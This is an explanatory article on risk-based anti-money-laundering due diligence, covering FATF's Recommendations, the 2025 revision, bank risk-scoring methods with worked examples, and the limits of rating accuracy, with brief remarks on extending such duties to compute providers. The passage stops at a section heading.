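# Risk-based due diligence: how supervisors judge it, why firms over-comply, and how it would apply to customers of computing power

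## What is risk-based due diligence, and what changed in 2012?

Risk-based due diligence is a form of regulation in which a firm must check its customers and match the depth of each check to the risk the customer poses. It developed in banking as a defence against money laundering (moving criminal proceeds through legitimate accounts and businesses to hide their origin) and the financing of terrorism. Casinos, estate agents, lawyers and accountants in many countries now work under some version of it too. The international requirements come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 founded in 1989. Since 2012 FATF has required countries to build their whole system on this risk-based approach. Its previous requirements, from 2003, allowed the approach in some areas but did not require it. Some proposals for governing AI would put similar duties on compute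 providers, companies that rent out computing power for training and running AI models.

### Who does what

FATF addresses its Recommendations to countries, which write them into national law, but FATF itself has no power over banks. Member countries evaluate one another's laws and practice, and FATF publishes lists of the countries that fall badly short. Within each country, a supervisor, often the central bank or a financial regulator, examines firms and can order corrections or impose penalties. Firms check their customers, who hand over documents and answer questions but usually never learn how the firm has rated them.

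Suppose a furniture importer applies to a bank for a business account. The importer is two years old and has three shareholders, the largest of which is a foreign company. The bank has to carry out customer due diligence. It confirms from a company register that the importer exists, and traces the foreign shareholder's ownership to identify the person who ultimately owns or controls the importer (the beneficial owner). It also asks what the account is for and, for as long as the account stays open, monitors whether the payments match that purpose.

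During these checks, the bank estimates how risky the importer is. A risk indicator, or red flag, is any observable fact that raises this estimate, such as a shareholder in a country with secret company registers, or heavy cash deposits in a trade where buyers normally pay by transfer. Inherent risk is the risk before the bank accounts for its own controls, and residual risk is what remains after them. An importer that trades with six countries may have a fairly high inherent risk but a modest residual risk if the bank screens every foreign payment. The bank applies enhanced measures where the risk is higher, such as asking where the owner's money came from, and may apply simplified measures, which are lighter than the normal checks, where the risk is lower. If the bank suspects a crime, it sends the authorities a confidential suspicious activity report.

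The supervisor may later review the importer's file to decide whether the bank judged the risk sensibly and did enough about it. The bank had to act without knowing what would satisfy the supervisor, an uncertainty called supervisory ambiguity. To avoid criticism, a bank can collect more documents than the importer's risk warrants or turn the importer away. Checks, reports, paperwork and refusals made for this reason are called defensive compliance.

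### Rules and standards

The bank's uncertainty comes from a choice lawmakers face between rules and standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, they leave most of the content to be decided when someone judges a particular case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats this choice as a question of cost.

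A rule takes a lot of work to write, because somebody has to study the activity and decide in advance the right answer for every situation the rule covers. After that, it is easy to apply. A standard is easy to write but takes more work to apply, because each driver or bank has to work out what a future judge will think reasonable, and the judge then has to work it out again.

So the balance depends heavily on how often a situation comes up. Write R for the extra cost of drafting a rule, n for the number of occasions on which people apply the law, s for the cost per occasion of working out a standard and r for the cost of looking up a rule. The rule is cheaper when

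R < n × (s − r).

As an invented example, suppose that a rule costs 2 million euros more to draft than a standard, but that a bank spends only 10 euros per customer looking up the rule, against 50 euros working out what the standard requires. The rule saves 40 euros per customer, so it recovers its extra drafting cost after 50,000 customers. If the situation arose only 200 times, the rule would have to save more than 10,000 euros each time to be cheaper overall.

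Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted. It is easier to find out what a rule requires, so more people do. A bank that cannot tell what its supervisor will consider reasonable has to guess, and there is no particular reason to expect its guess to match the level of care the lawmaker intended.

Kaplow separates this question of timing from the question of how detailed a rule is, which people often confuse with it. A rule can be crude (one threshold for every transaction) or detailed (a table with forty kinds of customer). The usual complaint that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones is largely a complaint about crude rules. A more detailed rule would make fewer of these errors but take more work to draft.

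Customer checks pull in both directions on this account. Banks open accounts by the million, which favours rules. But customers differ a great deal from one another, so a rule that fitted them all would be very long, and launderers can read it too. American banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, and enough people have split their deposits to stay under the line that Congress made the splitting a crime in itself. One would expect a sensible system to use rules for the parts of the job that hardly vary, such as establishing a customer's name, and standards for the parts that do. That is more or less what FATF ended up with. (FATF calls its entire body of requirements "the FATF Standards". The usage has nothing to do with Kaplow's, and the FATF Standards contain a good many rules in his sense.)

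### From 1990 to 2012

FATF issued its first Forty Recommendations in 1990 and revised them in 1996. The core duties for firms read like rules. Firms had to identify clients from an official or other reliable document, keep no anonymous accounts, and hold records for at least five years. Accounts of the period tend to call it prescriptive, which is roughly right for firms but less so for countries. In the introduction to the early text, FATF described the Recommendations as principles for action that left countries "a measure of flexibility rather than prescribing every detail". Firms also had to use some judgement, because they had to pay special attention to complex or unusually large transactions with no apparent economic purpose. But the early text contained no general instruction to apply more due diligence to some customers and less to others.

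The 2003 revision required firms to take the same basic steps with every customer, but let them decide the extent of those steps "on a risk sensitive basis", according to the type of customer, relationship or transaction. Firms had to do more for higher-risk categories, and a country could let them do less in certain circumstances where risks were low. These provisions were in individual Recommendations, mainly the one on customer due diligence, and a country that preferred uniform checks could keep most of them.

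FATF spent the following years publishing guidance on how a risk-based approach might work in different trades. It had doubts about some of these trades. In its paper for accountants in public practice, FATF (2008) discussed countries that had already put such duties on non-financial professions, but where it was uncertain whether those professions had enough experience to apply the approach effectively. Large banks were less hesitant, and the Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, had published its own guidance on the approach in 2006.

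After two public consultations, in October 2010 and June 2011, FATF adopted the present Recommendations on 16 February 2012. Recommendation 1, which in the 2003 text dealt with making money laundering a crime, now tells countries to assess their risks and apply a risk-based approach throughout. The passage on customer due diligence now says that firms "should", rather than "may", determine the extent of their measures according to risk. A bank that gives every customer an identical check was therefore acting within the 2003 wording but, at least on paper, fails to comply with the 2012 wording.

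Under the European Union's third money-laundering directive, of 2005, member countries could let firms skip most of the usual checks for certain categories of customer, such as companies listed on a regulated stock exchange. A bank needed only to establish that the customer belonged to the category. The fourth directive, of 2015, which carried the 2012 Recommendations into EU law, dropped those automatic categories. A bank now had to satisfy itself that the particular relationship carried a lower risk before applying simplified measures, and a stock-exchange listing became one piece of evidence for that conclusion. In Kaplow's terms, the EU replaced a rule with a standard, which moved the work of deciding whether a customer was lower-risk from the legislature to the bank.

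FATF's stated reason for the risk-based approach was efficiency. According to the introduction to its Recommendations, the approach gives countries more freedom in choosing their measures, so that they can "target their resources more effectively". Recommendation 1 calls it an essential foundation for allocating resources efficiently. FATF's *Public Consultation on AML/CFT and Financial Inclusion* (2024) reprints the introduction with later proposals marked (AML/CFT stands for anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism). The introduction presents the revision as strengthening the requirements for higher-risk situations, not as a general loosening, and as letting countries concentrate on areas where high risks remain or where they could apply the requirements better. For example, a bank that stops asking a pensioner for her employment history is supposed to use the time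 it saves to examine an importer with an opaque shareholder.

### Recommendation 1 and its interpretive note

Each Recommendation is short, and many have an interpretive note with the same force. Recommendation 1 first requires the government to identify, assess and understand the country's money-laundering and terrorist-financing risks, name an authority or mechanism to coordinate the work, and commit resources to it. Under the interpretive note, the assessment is meant to inform changes in the law, guide how the authorities allocate their own resources, and give firms information for their own risk assessments. The government must therefore keep it up to date and share it with firms. For example, if a national assessment finds that criminals move money through overpriced furniture shipments, the government should tell banks that serve furniture importers.

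When a country finds higher risks, it can either prescribe enhanced measures for all firms in the situation concerned or make sure that firms include the information in their own risk assessments and act on it. This is again Kaplow's choice between a rule and a standard, this time at the national level. FATF leaves the choice to each country, which can follow Recommendation 1 either way.

A bank must assess the risks posed by its customers, the countries it deals with, its products, services and transactions, and its delivery channels. It must document these assessments "to be able to demonstrate their basis", keep them current, and have a way of passing them to the authorities. Their nature and extent should suit the nature and size of the business, so a village savings bank can do a simpler assessment than a global bank. Supervisors may decide that individual written assessments are unnecessary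 in a sector whose risks are clear and well understood, but firms in that sector must still understand their risks.

The firm bases its policies, controls and procedures on its risk assessment, and senior management approves them. The firm must consider all the relevant factors together, both those that raise a customer's risk and those that lower it, before deciding the overall level. It can also apply different levels of due diligence to the same customer. For example, the bank might accept the importer after normal checks because its papers are in order, but monitor its payments more closely than usual because of the countries it trades with.

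Firms must apply enhanced measures wherever they or the country have identified a higher risk. They may apply simplified measures only if a lower risk has been identified, the finding is consistent with the country's own assessment, and there is no suspicion of money laundering or terrorist financing. A single suspicious payment from the importer would end any simplified treatment, even if the rest of the file were harmless. The country can specify the lower-risk categories itself, let firms apply simplified customer due diligence based on their own assessments, or do both.

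Exemptions go further than simplified measures because they let a country exclude a type of institution or activity from some of the Recommendations entirely. They require a *low* risk, whereas simplified measures require only a *lower* one. In the wording in force until 2025, FATF's *Recommendation 1* required "a proven low risk" and strictly limited and justified circumstances. Alternatively, it allowed an exemption for people or companies that carried out a financial activity only occasionally or on a very limited scale, unless that activity was transferring money.

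From 2012 to 2025, the note required countries to make firms do more where risks were higher. Where risks were lower, it stated that countries "may decide to allow" firms to do less, and firms in countries that allowed this could choose whether to do so. A bank therefore breached a specific clause if it treated even one high-risk customer as normal, but not if it treated all its low-risk customers that way, whatever the general principle of matching measures to risks implied.

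Under the note, countries should also consider a sector's capacity and experience before deciding how to implement the risk-based approach there, because the discretion it gives firms is "more appropriate in sectors with greater AML/CFT capacity and experience". This condition incorporates the 2008 concern about accountants. It would apply with some force to any industry new to these duties, including compute providers.

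### Recommendation 10

Recommendation 10 covers customer due diligence itself. It opens with a flat prohibition on anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names, and then fixes the moments at which a firm has to act:

- when it begins a business relationship;
- when a customer without an account makes an occasional transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, or certain wire transfers;
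- when it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, whatever the amount;
- when it doubts the identification data that it already holds.

At those moments, a firm has the same duties that the bank performed for the furniture importer. It must identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources, identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable measures to verify who that is, understand the purpose of the relationship, and keep the relationship under review. The firm must take all of these steps for every customer and decides only how far to go with each, "using a risk-based approach". Recommendation 10 therefore combines a rule about which steps to take with a standard for how much of each step is enough.

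The interpretive note gives optional examples of stricter and simpler checks. If the importer is higher risk, the bank could ask about the source of the owner's funds, require a senior manager's approval, find out the reasons for particular payments, or review the account more often. If the importer is lower risk, the bank could verify identity after opening the account instead of before, update its records less often, or infer the account's purpose from the type of business without asking. The note also lists circumstances that may indicate higher or lower risk. An unusually complex ownership structure, which the importer may well have, is on the higher-risk list, but the bank still has to decide whether it indicates higher risk in the importer's case.

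If the bank cannot complete the checks, it must refuse the account or transaction, or end any existing relationship, and consider sending a suspicious activity report. Under the text, a firm cannot accept a customer with no verifiable owner on the grounds that the customer is probably harmless.

### What stayed a rule

The 15,000 threshold is the clearest remaining example of the older style. If a customer without an account changes 15,100 euros in cash into dollars, the bank must identify her. If she changes 14,900 euros, the bank must identify her only if it suspects something or sees that the exchange is one of a linked series. Lower thresholds apply elsewhere, including 1,000 dollars or euros for certain wire transfers and 3,000 for casino customers. Firms must also keep their records for at least five years. Under the interpretive note to Recommendation 1, the level of risk can change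 how much information a firm collects, but the firm must keep whatever it has collected.

Firms have the least discretion when applying sanctions lists. Recommendations 6 and 7 require countries to have firms freeze, without delay, the assets of people and organisations on certain United Nations lists, which target terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. If the importer's beneficial owner is on such a list, the bank must apply the freeze even if it rated the company low-risk. FATF states in the interpretive note that the duties under Recommendation 7 bind every person and company and "are not risk-based".

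In October 2020 FATF nevertheless began requiring countries and firms to assess their proliferation financing risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that somebody breaches, fails to implement or evades the sanctions under Recommendation 7. The duty to freeze assets is still absolute. But a name search alone will not find a front company that acts for a listed person, and how much further a bank looks can depend on the risk. Much of FATF's text similarly combines a fixed duty with judgement about how hard to look for the cases it covers.

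Recommendation 12 treats foreign and domestic politically exposed persons differently. A politically exposed person is someone who holds or has held a prominent public function, such as a minister, a senior judge or the head of a state company. If the person comes from a foreign country, the firm must always obtain senior management's approval for the relationship, take reasonable measures to establish the source of the person's wealth and funds, and apply enhanced monitoring. If the person is domestic, these steps are compulsory only when the relationship is higher-risk. Firms have similar duties for family members and close associates. A finance minister with accounts at home and abroad is therefore subject to a risk-based standard at the domestic bank and a fixed rule at the foreign one.

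Correspondent banking, in which one bank holds accounts and makes payments for a bank in another country, also has a fixed list of required measures. Before opening such a relationship, the bank providing the service must gather information on the foreign bank's business and reputation, including any regulatory action against it, assess the foreign bank's controls against money laundering, obtain senior management's approval and make clear each bank's responsibilities. It may not deal with shell banks, which have no physical presence in the country that licensed them. Firms must also apply enhanced measures to customers from countries where FATF calls for this.

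Firms have some flexibility even where the Recommendations name a higher-risk activity and attach measures to it. They must apply all of the measures, but the extent may vary with the specific level of risk. For example, a bank must establish a foreign minister's source of wealth, but it decides whether a published salary scale is enough or whether it needs property records and tax returns, and the supervisor reviews that decision. A firm can therefore follow every rule and still not know whether its supervisor will find the work adequate.

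### The 2025 revision

By the early 2020s FATF was worried about how firms had used their discretion, especially about the people they had excluded. In late 2024 it opened a draft revision to public comment until 6 December. The draft proposed four main changes. It would change the word for the match between measures and risks, require supervisors to look at what firms do to reduce their risks, require countries to encourage simplified measures, and take a softer view of customers who never meet the firm in person.

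FATF (2025) reported more than 140 responses from banks, payment providers, insurers, lawyers, accountants, academics and non-profit organisations, but did not break down what each group asked for. There is a little more evidence of outside pressure in the consultation paper, where FATF explains that it is changing the vocabulary partly to bring its language closer to that of "financial inclusion stakeholders", and presents the package as a source of "greater confidence and assurance" for firms that want to use simplified measures. The revision that FATF approved in February 2025 included all four proposals.

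| Subject | Until February 2025 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Match between measures and risks | "commensurate" | "proportionate", with a definition |
| What countries do about lower risks | "may decide to allow simplified measures" | must "allow and encourage" simplified measures |
| Varying the measures for one customer | firms "may differentiate" their extent | firms must consider differentiating |
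| What supervisors review | firms' risk profiles and risk assessments | these and firms' risk mitigation measures |
| Remote customers and transactions | an example of potentially higher risk | an example only if appropriate mitigation is missing |

FATF gave two reasons. The first was that lighter checks for lower-risk customers would let more people open bank accounts. By FATF's figure, about 1.4 billion people had none. A person with no passport or proof of address may be unable to pass a normal check, even if she wants the account only to receive wages. The second reason was overcompliance, which FATF linked to how supervisors judge firms. It wanted supervisors to take account of the steps firms take to reduce risk, so as to avoid overcompliance "resulting from an only partial understanding of associated risks".

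That change may turn out to matter more than the new vocabulary. A supervisor who reads only a bank's risk assessment sees mostly inherent risk. The importer trades with six countries and has an opaque shareholder, so more checks always look prudent. Having to consider the bank's payment screening as well brings the supervisor closer to judging residual risk and gives them a reason to accept that the bank has already done enough. FATF also added that supervisors should ensure firms implement their duties proportionately, which in principle gives supervisors grounds to object when a firm does too much as well as when it does too little.

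The switch from "commensurate" to "proportionate" changes less. The consultation draft defined the two words together, as synonyms. In the version that FATF adopted, a proportionate measure "appropriately corresponds" to the level of risk that the firm or the country has found, and also mitigates the risk effectively. The definition gives a bank or its supervisor no way to measure the correspondence. The requirement to mitigate risk effectively could even lead a nervous firm to do more checks, because a heavier check will usually look more effective. Kaplow would class the whole definition as a standard, because its content has yet to be decided.

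"Allow and encourage" has more force, but it applies to governments. A country that gives its firms no room for simplified measures now falls short of Recommendation 1, which was not the case before 2025. According to a footnote in the consultation draft, governments could encourage firms through outreach or through guidance on when simplified measures are suitable and what they might look like. The firm's own obligation changed less, so the imbalance in the 2012 text has been reduced but not removed. A firm must *consider* treating different risks differently, and a bank that does so but keeps its full checks on everybody has arguably complied with this clause.

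The draft also proposed changing "proven" low risk to "assessed" low risk in the exemption clause. This would matter in practice because no one can prove that an activity carries little risk of undetected crime, but a government can assess the risk and publish the result. FATF's announcement mentions further clarity on exemptions among the adopted changes but doesn't give the wording.

In June 2025 FATF followed the revision with updated guidance on financial inclusion, first issued in 2011 and revised in 2013 and 2017. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025), the guidance collects the experience of developed and developing countries rather than offering a single model. It gives banks examples of simplified measures that other countries have accepted, but does not commit a bank's own supervisor to accepting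 them.

FATF has kept amending the Recommendations since then, and has rewritten Recommendation 16, on the information that must travel with a payment. The official page for the Recommendations, FATF (2012), gives June 2026 as the date of the latest update, but its table of amendments ends with February 2025. The most recent change to Recommendation 1 in that table is the February 2025 revision.

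## How does a firm assess risk?

Recommendation 1 requires a bank to assess its risks but does not prescribe a method. Banks generally make two assessments. In a business-wide risk assessment, a bank estimates how exposed the whole firm, or one of its divisions, is to money laundering and related crimes. In a customer risk assessment, it rates each customer, and the rating determines how closely it checks that customer. The business-wide assessment should shape the customer ratings. For example, if a bank concludes that criminals could exploit its trade-finance desk, customers who use that desk should receive higher risk ratings.

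The Wolfsberg Group's *Risk Assessment FAQs* (2015) set out what the group calls the conventional method, with sample scores and weights. In July 2025 the group promised to update the FAQs and its general guidance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Wolfsberg Group statement on the RBA* (2025), where RBA stands for risk-based approach. The group released the new general guidance, *Guidance on the Risk-Based Approach*, in June 2026 and announced it as the collective view of its twelve member banks (Wolfsberg Group, 2026). The new guidance contains principles and lists of risk factors but no weights, so readers still need the 2015 FAQs for the arithmetic.

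FATF's guidance for banks, *Risk-Based Approach for the Banking Sector* (2014), is a year older than the FAQs. A notice on the guidance's page warns that the text does not reflect the 2025 revision of Recommendation 1, and advises banks to read it alongside newer guidance on risk assessment and financial inclusion.

The World Bank, in *AML/CFT Supervisory Cycle*, also leaves the choice of method to firms, but it wants supervisors to offer a list of risk factors and a model method so that supervisors can compare firms' assessments. Like FATF, it favours giving inexperienced sectors less discretion. It would then increase their discretion in stages.

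### The business-wide assessment

The bank begins by listing threats, meaning the crimes whose proceeds might reach it and the ways they might arrive. It takes some of these from the national risk assessment and others from its own suspicious activity reports. A bank with many importers as customers would list the overpricing of goods, which lets a buyer send criminal money abroad disguised as payment for, say, furniture.

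It then chooses observable factors that make those threats more or less likely. The Wolfsberg Group sorts these factors into clients, products and services, countries, delivery channels (how customers open and use their accounts) and other conditions. The last category includes fast growth, a recent merger, a new computer system and high turnover among compliance staff, all of which can cause controls to fail.

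For each division, the bank counts how many customers, products and so on fall into each class of risk. Suppose a division has 20,000 customers and classes 14,000 as low risk, 5,000 as moderate and 1,000 as high. If those classes are worth 1, 3 and 5 points, the division's average client score is 1.7 out of 5. That low average doesn't show that 1,000 customers are high risk, so the Wolfsberg Group wants banks to be able to break the results down by product, country and client type.

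The bank repeats the exercise for the other groups of factors and gives each group a weight. The sample weights in the FAQs are 25–35% for clients, 20–30% each for countries and products, 10–15% for the mixed group and 5–10% for channels. A division that holds accounts for foreign banks might give more weight to countries than to client type. The weighted total is the division's inherent risk. Some banks instead estimate how likely various scenarios are and how much damage each would do.

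### Rating one customer

A bank can use most of the same factors to rate a single customer. Suppose it scores the furniture importer from 1 to 5 on four of them. It gives the importer 4 for customer type, because the company is young and its largest shareholder is a foreign company. It gives 2 for country, because none of the importer's six trading partners is on a FATF list. The product, a business account with frequent foreign payments, gets 3, and so does the delivery channel, because the importer applied online. With s for each score and w for each weight, and weights that add up to 1, the inherent risk is

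I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄.

The table works this out with two invented sets of weights.

| Factor | Score | Weight, set A | Result | Weight, set B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer type | 4 | 30% | 1.20 | 40% | 1.60 |
| Country | 2 | 30% | 0.60 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Product | 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Delivery channel | 3 | 15% | 0.45 | 15% | 0.45 |
| Total | | 100% | **3.00** | 100% | **3.20** |

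If the bank treats scores of 3.1 and above as high, the importer is medium-risk under set A and high-risk under set B. Set B moves ten percentage points of weight from country to customer type, which raises the total by 0.10 × (4 − 2) = 0.20. The effect is the weight moved times the gap between the two scores, so customers with very uneven scores are the most sensitive. The ranges in the Wolfsberg FAQs are wide enough to allow a shift of this size, so two banks could follow the same guidance, agree on every fact about the importer and still put it in different tiers.

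The bank also chooses the cut-off for a high-risk rating. *JevRisk* (2026), a study of automated risk scoring, treats this cut-off as dependent on how much risk the bank accepts and how many customers its analysts can review. A bank whose analysts can complete 2,000 enhanced reviews a year has a practical reason not to rate 5,000 customers as high-risk, whatever their scores.

Each tier comes with a set of checks and a review date. An invented but ordinary-looking scheme might be:

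| Score | Tier | Checks | Next full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.0 | Low | Simplified | After five years |
| 2.0 to below 3.1 | Medium | Normal | After three years |
| 3.1 and above | High | Enhanced, with proof of the source of the owner's money and a senior manager's approval | After one year |

The choice of weights therefore determines whether the importer's owner has to explain where the money came from, and whether the bank reviews the file every year or every three years. In the EU, firms will have less say over what the checks contain. In September 2026 the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) finished its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026), which specify the information that firms collect for normal, simplified and enhanced checks. Firms will still do most of the sorting of customers into tiers.

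In a weighted average, low scores can offset a high one. A foreign minister who opens a plain savings account in person might score 5 for customer type and 1 for everything else, which averages 2.20 under set A, well inside the medium tier. But Recommendation 12 requires stricter measures for her whatever her score, so the bank needs an automatic trigger that moves her to the high tier. Banks can also use triggers for missing information. In the Wolfsberg Group's example, an answer of "unknown" automatically leads to a high rating.

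Staff can also override a score. The FAQs call for a documented reason and approval from someone with the authority to give it, and they say that needing an override may be a sign that the method is weak. They also say that raising a risk rating is easier to justify than lowering one, although both should be possible. Wrongly raising the importer's rating creates some paperwork, while an analyst who wrongly lowers it may have to defend the decision to an examiner.

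The bank should reassess the importer before the scheduled review date if something important changes, such as its owner or payment pattern. The 2026 Wolfsberg Group guidance adds that repeated changes to a customer's key details may themselves indicate risk if they have no clear business reason.

### Controls and residual risk

To get from inherent to residual risk, the bank has to estimate how much its own controls achieve. The Wolfsberg FAQs list twelve groups of controls, including customer due diligence, transaction monitoring, training and record-keeping. For each group, the bank asks whether the control is well designed and whether it works in practice, and might grade it "satisfactory", "needs improvement" or "deficient". One option is for the business unit to grade itself, after which specialists can challenge its answers using audit results and other tests. The bank then weights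 the grades. (The sample weights for controls add up to 100% only if every one of the twelve is at the very bottom of its suggested range, so no bank can have followed them closely.)

If the controls remove a share c of the inherent risk I, the residual risk is

R = I × (1 − c).

Suppose that the bank's importers as a group have an inherent risk of 3.00. If the bank believes that its controls remove 40% of the risk, the residual risk is 1.8. If it believes that they remove 20%, the residual risk is 2.4. The cut-offs above rate the first score low and the second medium. The gap of 0.6 is three times the difference that changing the weights made to the importer's score.

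The bank has not measured either percentage. To measure c, it would have to know how much laundering would have occurred without its controls and how much occurs despite them. The multiplication also requires a score of 4 to mean twice as much risk as a score of 2, but the scores were meant only to rank customers.

Many banks instead read the residual risk from a table, which avoids the multiplication but still depends on self-assessment. The Wolfsberg Group sensibly suggests that such tables should never give a business with high inherent risk a low residual risk, however good its controls, but its own sample table breaks this rule. Controls that score 90% or more give a low residual risk, 80–89% a moderate one and anything less a high one. These bands are the same for every level of inherent risk, so a bank that copied the table would get the same results without assessing inherent risk.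 A high-risk division with controls at 90% would be rated low, while a low-risk division with controls at 79% would be rated high. The group does describe its samples as neither exhaustive nor binding.

Under the FAQs, a bank that starts a project to repair a weak control cannot count the project as reducing residual risk until the next assessment, when the bank can check whether the repair worked.

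European firms will soon have to defend their risk assessments more carefully. On 2 December 2026 AMLA published guidelines on how banks, lawyers, notaries and other firms assess risk across their business (Abbott Pugh, 2026, *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*). The draft had proposed four minimum requirements for firms of every type and left each firm responsible for fitting the assessment to its own business (AMLA, 2026, *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on business-wide risk assessment*). According to Paperjam's *Risque anti-blanchiment*, the final guidelines set a common method for the whole EU, pay new attention to the evasion of financial sanctions, and require firms to show how their controls actually reduce risk. Many may find that difficult, since regulated firms already struggle to show that their controls stay effective as they grow and enter new countries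 (Prickett, 2026, *Financial firms failing to prove that AML and CTF controls can keep pace*).

### Where the numbers come from

When banks assign a score, such as a 4 for customer type, they draw on national risk assessments, published lists of risk factors, the practice of other banks and past cases.

Banks can use some national risk assessments more directly than others. Malaysia's uses four bands (high, medium-high, medium and low), while the American one describes risks in prose without assigning categories, as the Basel Institute on Governance's *Streamlining the risk-based approach to anti-money laundering compliance* points out. A bank in Malaysia can copy a band into its model, but an American bank has to convert the prose into numbers itself, and two banks may arrive at different numbers from the same text.

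Published lists are easier to use, especially for countries, but they are crude. The Basel Institute criticises country models that rely mainly on sanctions lists or lists of offshore centres. Harari, Kafteranis and colleagues (2025), in *Know your red flags*, argue that official blacklists reflect politics. They cite research finding that countries with little geopolitical power are over-represented, while powerful countries with the same characteristics, such as the United States, are absent. Lists also sort cases into only two categories. The risk models of the Spanish notaries' supervisory authority, for instance, use categories such as domestic or foreign, and listed or not listed.

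Harari and colleagues would replace the lists with a scale from 0 to 100 for how much financial secrecy each country offers, and combine it with the value of a transaction to get a risk score. They tried this on more than 18,000 transactions from 534 suspicious activity reports leaked to journalists. The scale is finer than a blacklist, but the Tax Justice Network, where most of the team works, compiles the secrecy index. Banks had also already reported every transaction in the sample, so the test could rank reported payments but not show whether the score separates criminal payments from innocent ones.

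To rate types of customer, banks can use guidance from other banks. The sample ratings in the Wolfsberg Group's FAQs put a privately held operating company at low risk, a private company that does not operate a business at moderate, and a company with bearer shares (which belong to whoever physically holds them) at high. By those ratings, the importer would be low-risk, not a 4. In its 2026 guidance, the group tells banks to consider how complex a company's ownership is and how recently it was formed, which would support a higher rating for the importer. Neither document gives evidence of how often companies of each kind launder money.

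Past cases are the closest thing a bank has to evidence of risk. They include prosecutions, penalties against other banks and the bank's own suspicious activity reports. An industry with no such history, such as computing power rental, would have to start from the other sources or from guesswork.

### Why banks rarely learn whether a rating was right

A bank can compare its credit ratings with actual defaults within a few years and correct its model. It usually cannot check its money-laundering ratings this way because, as Harari and colleagues note, a bank that files a suspicious activity report often does not learn what became of it. They cite work from 2007 that named three conditions for risk-based decisions to function: a shared definition of risk, a model that quantifies it, and feedback from outcomes. Banks have plenty of models but mostly lack feedback.

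The cases a bank discovers can mislead it, because it looks hardest at the customers it already rates as high-risk. Suppose that 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 customers launder money, and that the bank picks 10,000 customers for the high-risk tier at random. About 100 launderers land in that tier and 900 outside it. If enhanced checks expose half of the launderers in the high-risk tier and normal checks expose one in twenty of the others, the bank finds about 50 among its 10,000 high-risk customers and 45 among the remaining 90,000. The bank will therefore find launderers ten times as often in the high-risk tier, even though its ratings contain no information about who launders money. It could correct for this by running enhanced checks on a random sample of the other customers, but it would have to pay for extra checks on people it had rated as lower-risk.

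Better statistics alone would not solve the problem. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) lists two further difficulties: potential laundering makes up only a small fraction of transactions, and launderers use many methods and keep changing them. A model fitted to cases from five years ago may be tuned to methods that are no longer common.

Two recent studies show how researchers work around the missing outcomes. In *Anti-Money Laundering Machine Learning Pipelines*, Namdar, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify high-risk bank clients in a dataset of 195,789 customers from a University of Toronto competition. *JevRisk*, from November 2026, uses the same number of customers and so very probably the same data. The customers are synthetic, each with a gender, occupation, age, length of relationship and set of transactions,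 and 2.82% of them, or about 5,500, are labelled high-risk. The researchers set aside about 20% of the customers to represent the data a bank would already have, and tested on the rest. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen high-risk customer a higher score than a randomly chosen low-risk one. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

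The high-risk label in *JevRisk* is a rating by Scotiabank, a Canadian bank, not a record of who committed a crime. Even an AUC of 1 would mean only that the model matched Scotiabank's ratings. Such a model could help a bank rate customers faster or more consistently, but its score would not show whether Scotiabank's ratings were right. If they were wrong, a model would score higher by reproducing the mistakes.

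Other research suggests that banks could at least use better data. In *Improving client risk classification with machine learning*, adding company accounts and credit scores to the model greatly improved its accuracy and made it easier to cut false alarms without missing more suspicious transactions. Harari and colleagues cite current false-positive rates from 30% to over 95%. The range is wide partly because studies count different things. The figures also come from work on suspicious transactions, so they do not give an error rate for customer ratings.

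### What tends to go wrong

A poor assessment can go uncorrected for years because it is hard to show that a score is wrong. The best recent evidence on ordinary practice comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British supervisor, which in 2025 reviewed both kinds of assessment at building societies, payment firms, wealth managers and other firms. The FCA reported in *Risk assessment processes and controls* that most of the firms had a business-wide assessment, but few had identified the relevant risks and tailored the assessment to their own business. It gave no counts, only words like "most" and "few", so its findings show which faults are familiar but not how common they are.

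*FCA highlights shortcomings in UK firms' financial crime risk assessments*, by the law firm Freshfields, reports that some assessments dealt mainly with fraud or with generic risks, and that some firms could not explain how a risk on their list affected their own business. One would expect these problems from a firm that starts with somebody else's template. A template lists the risks of an average bank, so a payment company that fills it in will miss the risks that apply only to payment companies.

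A bank can also adjust the scores to get the result it wants. A manager who wants to keep the importer out of the high tier can make a reasonable-sounding case for set A, and one who fears criticism can do the same for set B. Raising a division's estimate of its controls from 20% to 40% is even easier. The Wolfsberg FAQs try to limit this by asking banks to document every change of method, have it approved and consider whether the results are still comparable with the previous year's. These steps make a convenient change visible, but they don't establish which version was correct.

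Old data causes less obvious errors. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes how banks traditionally built a customer's profile when the account was opened and often left the rating unchanged unless somebody updated it by hand. *Flushing out the money launderers with better customer risk-rating models*, by the consultancy McKinsey, likewise says that banks seldom refresh this information, and calls the resulting scores "notoriously inaccurate". That is a strong phrase from a firm that advises banks, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the inaccuracy without known outcomes. It is easy to believe, though, that ratings become less accurate as the data ages. If the importer switches from furniture to second-hand phones in its third year, a rating from its first year won't reflect the new business.

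Perhaps the most serious fault is a business-wide assessment that has no effect on anything else. The FCA found little evidence that firms linked their risk assessments, decisions and monitoring, and very few had documented any actions that resulted from an assessment. Freshfields notes that the better firms turned the risks in their business-wide assessment into specific weights or questions in the customer ratings. Without that step, a bank might name overpriced imports as its greatest threat and then rate the furniture importer without asking what it pays for its chairs.

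## How does a supervisor judge whether a risk assessment is adequate?

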